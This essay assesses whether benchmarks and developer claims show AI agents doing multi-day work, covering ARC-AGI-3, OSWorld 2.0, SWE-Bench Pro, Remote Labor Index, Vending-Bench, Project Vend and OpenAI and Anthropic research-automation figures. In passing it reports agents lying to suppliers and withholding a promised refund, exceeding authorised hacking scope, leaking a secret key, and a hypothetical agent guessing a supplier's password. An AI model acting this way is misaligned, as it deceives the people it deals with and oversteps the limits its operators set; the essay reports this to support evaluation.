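The human comparison supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's testers had no notepad and no computer to run code on, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few written notes about what had happened would surely have needed more moves. If the goal is to compare a model with people who are new to the game, letting it remember its own deductions seems closer to their conditions than making it forget them.

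The settings also contain no knowledge of the games, unlike harnesses that supply a map or a puzzle-solving helper. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 while looking at a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's gain covered nearly all of the 55 semi-private games, so it can't have come from help with a few familiar ones.

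François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts this distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

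The argument for a common harness is that it makes models' scores comparable. After Astra's launch, many reports contrasted its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The 99.9% reflects improvements in both the model and its memory. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

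Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check what the model carries forward. The notes are visible in the Standard harness, so ARC Prize could see that Astra had invented a compact notation for one game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for changing the length of a coloured mechanism. But ARC Prize acknowledges that even in the Standard harness, a model may use tools behind the developer's interface without outsiders knowing.

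Using the same harness for every model does not give them all an equal chance. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning is hurt more than one trained to write everything down. The Decoder raises the related question of whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already present in Claude's interface.

The sensible way to decide whether an agent has reached a milestone is to test the configuration people would use and name that configuration in the claim, so the 99.9% score counts. The common harness is safer for judging how much better one model is than another, despite its faults. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

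### Human parity

Before any model came close, ARC Prize wrote in its paper that an AI system beats the benchmark when it is at least as efficient as people on private games it sees for the first time. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a statement included in OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark." He didn't mention the harness in the statement.

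Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models that eventually solved the games to need far more exploration than people.

Whether Astra needed the adapter to match humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The baseline describes the median person among those who completed a level, and many people had dropped out by the later levels. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness falls short of that baseline but is higher than the average tester's score, which is an estimated 48% on the easier public games.

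### How new were the games?

No model had seen the private games, but developers could have trained models on many similar ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct mapping from ARC's numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include the mapping or name the test. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tries to discount scores from systems specially prepared for the format, but it can't be sure what a developer trained on.

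Claude Opus 5 drew some suspicion because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this genre, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

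The result would still be useful after such training, since people who have played many puzzle games are also better at new ones. But the score would measure how fast an agent learns an unfamiliar puzzle game, and would be weaker evidence of how fast it would learn an unfamiliar job.

### A closed world with fixed rules

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress in generalisation and a step change in what frontier models can do. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, although others were using such scores to announce an AGI era. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

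The paper had already described the gap between AI and people as a moving target that would require new tests, which counters the suspicion that ARC Prize moved the bar after Astra cleared it. The suspicion is understandable, because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra had just matched people at acquiring skills. But AGI, like the levels of Morris and colleagues, is easier to rule out than to confirm. Passing ARC-AGI-3 only removes the good evidence against AGI that failing it had provided.

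Determinism makes the games much easier to learn. If pressing a key lengthens a bar once, it will do so every time, so a single trial is enough to establish the rule. Astra's notation depended on this, because a list of exact steps is useful only if each step does what it did before. If one key instead worked 70% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart at the usual statistical standards would take about 90 presses of each. ARC-AGI-3 rewards agents for drawing firm conclusions from one trial, but under those conditions such conclusions would often be wrong. The same problem arises outside games, where a supplier may answer a polite reminder one month and ignore the same reminder the next.

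Closed goals also help. When the agent completes a level, the game moves on to the next, which clearly shows the agent that its theory was right. A bookkeeper who finishes the quarter's accounts gets no such confirmation, because the totals can agree even when half the travel costs are in the wrong category.

The objection applies less to some kinds of work. A compiler or a spreadsheet formula gives the same output for the same input, and a programmer can use automatic tests to check whether code meets its specification. An agent that quickly works out the rules of a strange game might well do the same with an unfamiliar software library. ARC Prize's test doesn't cover less predictable worlds, so it hasn't shown that Astra would fail in one. A simple experiment would be to make each key in the existing games fail one time in five, then retest both people and models.

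The games' short length is a more basic limitation for judging whether agents can work for days. People who solved a game took a median of 8.1 minutes.

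## From benchmark scores to real work

Newer benchmarks often test office work instead of puzzles, but a high score on one of them shows that an agent could do the job only if several assumptions hold, and each has failed in at least one case. The score has to count finished jobs, the tasks have to be fair, and whoever ordered the work has to be willing to accept it. If the test was a simulation, the agent also has to cope with real customers and suppliers. If an employer wants more products, more activity has to lead to them.

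### Two scores on one benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced a benchmark of 108 desktop computer tasks for agents. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding receipts in an email inbox and charges in a bank account, looking up the employee's details in an old report, and entering everything in an outdated web form. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

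The bank and the inbox are copies, among the 31 websites XLANG Lab built so that every agent starts from the same state and a program can inspect the result. When the agent stops, the program compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. An AI model judges what the program can't, which accounts for less than 12% of the total score.

There are two ways to turn the checkpoints into a percentage, and *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes them as formulas. If s is the share of credit an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

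partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

When the benchmark came out in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore completed about one task in five and earned an average of 43% of the credit on the rest. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6%. Anyone comparing that with the 20.6% could easily have concluded that agents had gone from finishing a fifth of the tasks to nearly three quarters in about ten weeks.

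They hadn't, because the 72.6% is a partial score. OpenAI's table labels it as one, but Business Standard reported it simply as Astra's score on a test of operating a computer. The models also attempted different tasks, with Opus 4.8 attempting all 108 in the June release and Astra attempting the 82 in the August release that work without internet access. So even the partial scores, 54.8% for Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for Astra, are only roughly comparable.

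Looking at models that have both scores is more informative. The June figures below come from XLANG Lab, and the August figures come from an Anthropic table that the software company Vellum reproduced.

| Model | Task release | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 72.9% | 36.1% |
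| Claude Opus 5 | August | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Fable 5 completed 36.1% of the tasks, and its partial score is almost the same as Astra's. Astra may have completed about as many, but that inference is unreliable because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned nearly equal partial credit in the same table, and Opus 4.7 completed noticeably more tasks. Anthropic had also changed some of the tasks and their grading. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline tasks under the official settings, about five points below Anthropic's figure for the same model.

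The improvement since June looks large under either scoring rule, but a percentage is close to useless unless the reader knows which rule produced it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark, using a figure from Anthropic's own table. That would mean the model finished nearly nine tasks in ten if the score is binary, but if the score gives partial credit, the model could in principle have finished none.

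The right scoring rule for a milestone depends on who will use the work. Binary scoring suits a business owner who wants a stand-in for her bookkeeper, because an expense claim with one wrong amount will be sent back. Partial credit has some value for an owner who wants an assistant, provided that a person can see which part is missing. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. A claim with one of these errors looks finished, so it will often be hard for a person to see what is missing.

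Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. These are older models, and newer ones presumably do better. Still, a benchmark whose median task takes 1.6 hours can't test a claim about tasks that take days.

An agent with a higher score can also cost more per completed task. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks but cost about $196 for each one it completed. An employer who pays by the finished job might therefore prefer GPT-5.5 despite its lower score.

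The tasks are realistic in form, but most were not written by people who do such work for a living. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to supply many. An accountant might find the expense claim convincing but notice that it lacks the problems that usually delay her work.

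### Faulty tasks

A scoring program can also score work incorrectly. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only that the route passes the right places, an agent can submit a driving route and still get credit. Conversely, a program can reject good work because of a harmless difference in formatting.

Coding benchmarks have produced scores that are too low and scores that are too high, despite their reputation for objectivity. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source software. An agent reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the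 benchmark, so an agent that fixed everything properly could still have lost many points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores.

OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

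The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran each flagged task's tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. Both reviews found tests that check for details the instructions never mention, instructions that are misleading or omit a requirement, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

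A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the other count, it was at least 56. OpenAI doesn't discuss this implication. Thin tests explain some of these passes, because they let weak solutions through, but neither group found enough thin tests to account for all of them. At least 26 of the passes, or 36 on the engineers' count, were on tasks with a different main fault, such as tests that require something the instructions omit. An agent can pass such a task if its solution happens to match what the tests check for, or if it remembers the original fix.

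Some broken tasks are too hard and others too easy, so the score is hard to correct, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 80%. If every broken task were impossible, dividing the number of solved tasks by the number of sound tasks would give the true rate. The audit may also have missed faults, because nobody gave the same scrutiny to the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure coding models, but here it was withdrawing its own advice, and the engineers it hired gave harsher assessments than its software did. The result is a good reason not to write "80% on SWE-Bench Pro" into a milestone, even though the number is precise and anyone can check it.

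### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even fair tests cover only what a program can check, and maintainers, the people who look after a software project, care about more than that. When a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, a maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or sends it back.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR took five models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems; the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests much as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged.

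The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR takes this as a sign of how much the maintainers' verdicts vary, and divides every AI result by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, which raises the AI scores, the maintainers' results averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. Some rejections were about style, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases, the change passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, or it broke something else.

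METR also found signs that the maintainers' scores are rising more slowly than the automatic ones, by about 10 points a year. It calls this evidence weak because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. METR had to assume that a solution that fails the tests would also fail review. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a solution the maintainers would have accepted. OpenAI found unfair tests in more than half of its sample. Most of the conflict probably arises because the two counted different things. OpenAI chose problems that models often fail, where unfair tests should be common, and counted tests that could reject a correct solution. METR counted solutions that the tests had actually rejected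 unfairly, and a model that fails an unfair test may have written a bad solution anyway. But because METR checked only 27 problems, the real rate could be several times higher than one in 27.

METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, with 18 tasks, one model, and its own staff as reviewers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions were ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. This fits the idea that passing tests predicts acceptance less well as tasks get longer, though the model and the reviewers also differed.

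As METR says, these results don't show that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints, as OpenAI seems to believe. When it ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary complexity, and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Whether an agent has reached a milestone may depend on whether a round of review comments counts as an intervention. Under a strict reading of "unaided", an agent that needs such a round would fail, as would most junior programmers.

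### Jobs that customers paid for

Freelance projects let evaluators apply the customer's standard to more than code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a test built around real freelance projects. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen describes the current design and results in *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The test has 240 jobs from the freelancing platform Upwork, which are worth more than 140,000 dollars in total and took people an average of 29 hours each. For each job, an agent gets the client's brief and files, up to 24 hours, and a budget. Professionals then judge whether its work is as good as the freelancer's.

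The best agent completed 2.5% of the jobs when the test appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%. The ranking of 10 November was:

| Model | Jobs completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

This is probably the closest available test of "three days of work unaided", because 29 hours is between three and four working days and the agent gets no help. Fable 5.2 would fail if the criterion were a 50% success rate. With 240 jobs, the margin of error is about six points either way, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The other models score far lower.

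However, the mean price of a job was nearly 600 dollars but the median was 200, so a few large projects probably pull up the average time as well. Many of the jobs must have taken well under three days, and those could make up most of the 41.3%. Anyone using the result to judge a milestone about job length would need the success rate for the long jobs alone.

Agents' success also varies by type of work. According to Scale AI, they do best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. They have most trouble with jobs in which many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. Programming jobs also often go wrong, even though the same models do well on coding benchmarks. This may be partly because freelance clients want a working product, while benchmarks usually test one change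 to a product that already works.

The Center for AI Safety reports that the score doubles every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling rate is right for the past year, but the score can double only once more, to 83%, because it cannot exceed 100%. The sample also leaves out conversations with the client and projects that last for months, so completing 41% of these jobs does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote work.

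### A simulated shop and a real one

A freelance job ends when the agent delivers a file. An agent running a shop also has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, and evaluators can compare how it runs a simulated shop with how it runs a real one.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays $2 a day for the location, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

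That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. People stocked the shelves when the agent asked them to. The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

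The simulation had shown that agents can lose track of what they are doing, but it gave much less indication of how real customers would behave. Simulated buyers responded to prices, while the office staff haggled, joked and tested what they could get away with.

Vending-Bench 2 made the simulation harsher. It lasts a simulated year, and some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. When the new version appeared in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 a few months later, still a small part of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund it never paid, which the final bank balance doesn't show.

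The second phase of Project Vend went better than the first. Newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and had to check prices and delivery times before agreeing to anything. The shop mostly stopped losing money and opened branches in New York and London. The models, tools and procedures all changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The agent was still easy to fool, and was once ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids.

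The agents in both phases date from 2025, so the shop's results are weak evidence of what current models could earn. The comparison is still useful because it shows that simulations tend to leave out people who have their own reasons for wanting the agent to make a mistake.

### More code and a little more software

Software companies already use agents on a large scale, so researchers can measure the effect on what developers produce. The size of the effect depends heavily on what they count. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study, downloads did not rise to match.

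Some of the extra code may be worthless, a complaint the maintainers in METR's study would recognise, but a gap of this size could appear even if all of it were good. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and that people spend the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, and releases rise by 30%. The 36% is only an illustration, since Demirer and colleagues measured activity, not hours, but it shows that a very capable coding agent can have a modest effect on a company's output.

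For the same reason, modest output is weak evidence against a capability milestone. An agent could do three days of programming well while its pull requests wait a week for review. A high count of pull requests is also poor evidence for a milestone, because developers may be splitting their work into smaller pieces.

A single large job can be more revealing. In 2026, agents under human supervision ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. This is good evidence that agents can contribute to a long, connected piece of work. The 11 days are running time, and a programmer working alone would surely have taken much longer.

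The port was also an unusually favourable job. Someone porting a program doesn't have to decide what it should do, because the old version shows that, and comparing the two versions exposes many mistakes. A company that asked agents to spend 11 days designing a new product would have no such reference. The port also succeeded with supervisors, so it supports a claim that agents can do long jobs with help, and a milestone would have to specify how much help.

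### Staying within instructions

Suppose an agent doing a company's bookkeeping can't find an invoice, so it guesses the password to the supplier's system and downloads a copy. The accounts are now correct, and the agent would pass a benchmark that checks only the accounts. But the company's owner would probably not say that the agent had done the job she gave it.

Less dramatic cases occur in ordinary testing. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key left in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately from the scores.

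Developers have also begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. On a set of computer tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, the rate was 22.0% for Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.4% for Astra. The three models' partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are fairly similar, between 65.7% and 72.6%, so obedience evidently varies a good deal among agents of similar ability. These are OpenAI's own tests, and its newest model came out best. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI again listed staying within scope among a model's qualities, separately from its scores on professional tasks.

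A clean test result offers limited reassurance. In 2026, agents acted effectively on real systems without authorization, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its scope.

A good argument for making obedience part of the criterion is that instructions usually include limits, written or not, and work that breaks them isn't the work the employer ordered. Morris and colleagues take this view when they require a fully autonomous agent to act as people intend. The argument against this is that the criterion would hide the most alarming cases. An agent that breaks into a supplier's system has shown considerable skill. If its disobedience counts only as a failure, people who use the milestone to judge how dangerous agents have become will underestimate the danger.

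The two uses call for different numbers, much as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. For example, an agent might attempt 100 jobs and complete 70, but go beyond its instructions in 15 of those and in 10 of the jobs it fails. An employer deciding whether the agent can do the work should use 55%, the share it completed within the rules. A forecaster asking what the agent can accomplish should use 70%. Someone deciding whether to give it access to the company's bank account should look first at the 25 jobs in which it acted without permission.

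## Milestones that developers have declared reached

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their own research AI agents do. The figures cover real work that somebody needed, which benchmarks can only simulate. But the companies wrote or chose the criteria, made most of the measurements and announced the results themselves.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), such an intern can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

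Earlier descriptions of OpenAI's goal were worded differently. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Sam Altman from a livestream in October 2025. Heaven (2026) described the goal in March in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

| Date | Name of the goal | Length of task | Human role |
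|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "intern-level AI research assistant" | Not stated | Not stated, though an assistant normally has a boss |
| March 2026 | "autonomous AI research intern" | A few days | Little, if "autonomous" is meant seriously |
| September 2026 | "automated research intern" | Includes tasks of a few days | A person directs the work |

Altman had hardly set a standard in October 2025, so this definition did not lower it. It is easier to meet than the March version, though. The tasks are the same length, but they are now "well-defined", and "autonomous" has become "under human direction". This may not be a deliberate retreat, since the March wording reached the public through a journalist, and human interns also work under direction. Still, the fullest of the three definitions appeared in the same post that declared the goal met.

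The September definition also doesn't specify a success rate, a cost, or a limit on interventions or attempts. It requires only that the tasks include some that take a few days, so one closely supervised success at that length would arguably meet it.

### The evidence for the claim

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, the figure that attracted most attention. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday. Those hours could be one long project or fifty half-hour tasks. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 times the running time doesn't necessarily produce 3.1 times as much research.

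By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers work five days in seven, that is about 8 per working day, so the change of unit hides part of the increase. But this figure too measures how much the agents run, not how long a job they can finish.

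Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether other agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This may inflate the success rates, because the outcome of a week of exploratory analysis is often unclear, unlike that of a bug fix.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The definition allows human direction, so these results are compatible with it, but they would disappoint a researcher who hoped to leave the intern unsupervised for days.

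The text of the September post gives no success rate for tasks longer than eight hours. Three working days is 24 hours, so OpenAI announced a milestone about multi-day tasks with published results that stop at one day. The headline results in a November update, also titled OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, stop at the same length. They count only tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
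|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The logistic curve that METR uses allows a rough extrapolation to longer tasks. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October results imply a success rate of about 17% on a 24-hour task, and the March results imply about 3%. This is a guess based on two data points, and directed agents would do better, but it suggests that an agent left alone with a three-day research task would usually have failed, even a month after the announcement.

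Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March could also come from changes in which tasks people choose to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the agents' overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers switched to delegating four times as many monitoring tasks as coding tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any change in the agents.

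Naam argues that OpenAI's data refute the popular forecasts. He puts the agents' 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and a three-day task is 90 times as long. He calculates that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. However, researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder tasks of the same length, which complicates that comparison.

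His figure doesn't refute the intern claim, because it concerns what agents do reliably and alone, while OpenAI's definition covers what they can do with direction and doesn't specify a success rate. But the word "intern" suggests someone who can be trusted with more than 15 minutes of work.

The researchers' stated preferences are better evidence for the claim. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but the respondents assign such work every day. Their preference shows that the agents are very useful, but not that they can finish three-day tasks. A fast assistant that needs correcting every hour could be more useful than a slow one that doesn't. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also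 reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI may well have a system that has carried out some research tasks of a few days under direction. OpenAI's published figures don't show how often the system does this.

### An outside test of AI research

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's records, but they can give agents research questions of their own. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, have an agent try to answer it, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

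They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for experiments, and access to the open web.

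The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments themselves. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

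The agents lacked judgement. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before anyone read them.

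This test was harder than the one OpenAI's definition requires, because the questions were open-ended and nobody directed the work. The engineering alone would probably have taken a person several days, so the experiment gives the intern claim some support. It counts against the stronger claim that a researcher can hand an agent a question and come back for the answer. That ability is closer to the "legitimate AI researcher" that Altman hoped for by March 2028.

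Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may have preferred their own approach, and some had co-authored the experiment. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. But scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw similar failures, so OpenClaw probably didn't cause them. Several better models have come out since and might do better.

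### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, measures how much of the work AI does. It uses Epoch AI's ratings, which run from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (the AI works alone). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic sampled tasks from internal work records, including Slack messages, and had Claude rate each one.

In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at AL4, where AI "leads", up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where AI collaborates under close human direction. None was at AL5, where, according to Mint, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

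The word "leads" is easy to misread. At AL4, a person still makes the request, supervises the work and approves the result. But the headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could suggest that Claude decides what Anthropic investigates.

The index also depends on where Claude draws the vague boundary between AL3 and AL4. If the true shares were 20% at AL4 and 70% at AL3, but Claude rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and one in twenty AL4 tasks as AL3, the index would be 26% instead of 20%. Errors like these can't easily explain the whole rise since February. The same error rates would probably have put February's index above 1% too, unless there was very little collaboration to misjudge then.

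According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring how much of this work an AI leads, and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The records may also introduce bias. For example, if two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a line of work and one of them then types a single instruction to Claude, a rater reading Slack would see Claude's long report but not the researchers' conversation.

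The index also cannot show whether Claude works for days, because its ratings leave out the length of tasks. More importantly, both the index and OpenAI's figures show that people still direct or supervise nearly all of this work.

### A threshold with duties attached

A company doesn't have to do anything after announcing a research intern or a 26% share, but some milestones are thresholds in a safety policy, and reaching one of those commits the company to precautions.

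A capability threshold can change what a company does within days, even when the company only suspects that a model has reached it. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power it allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

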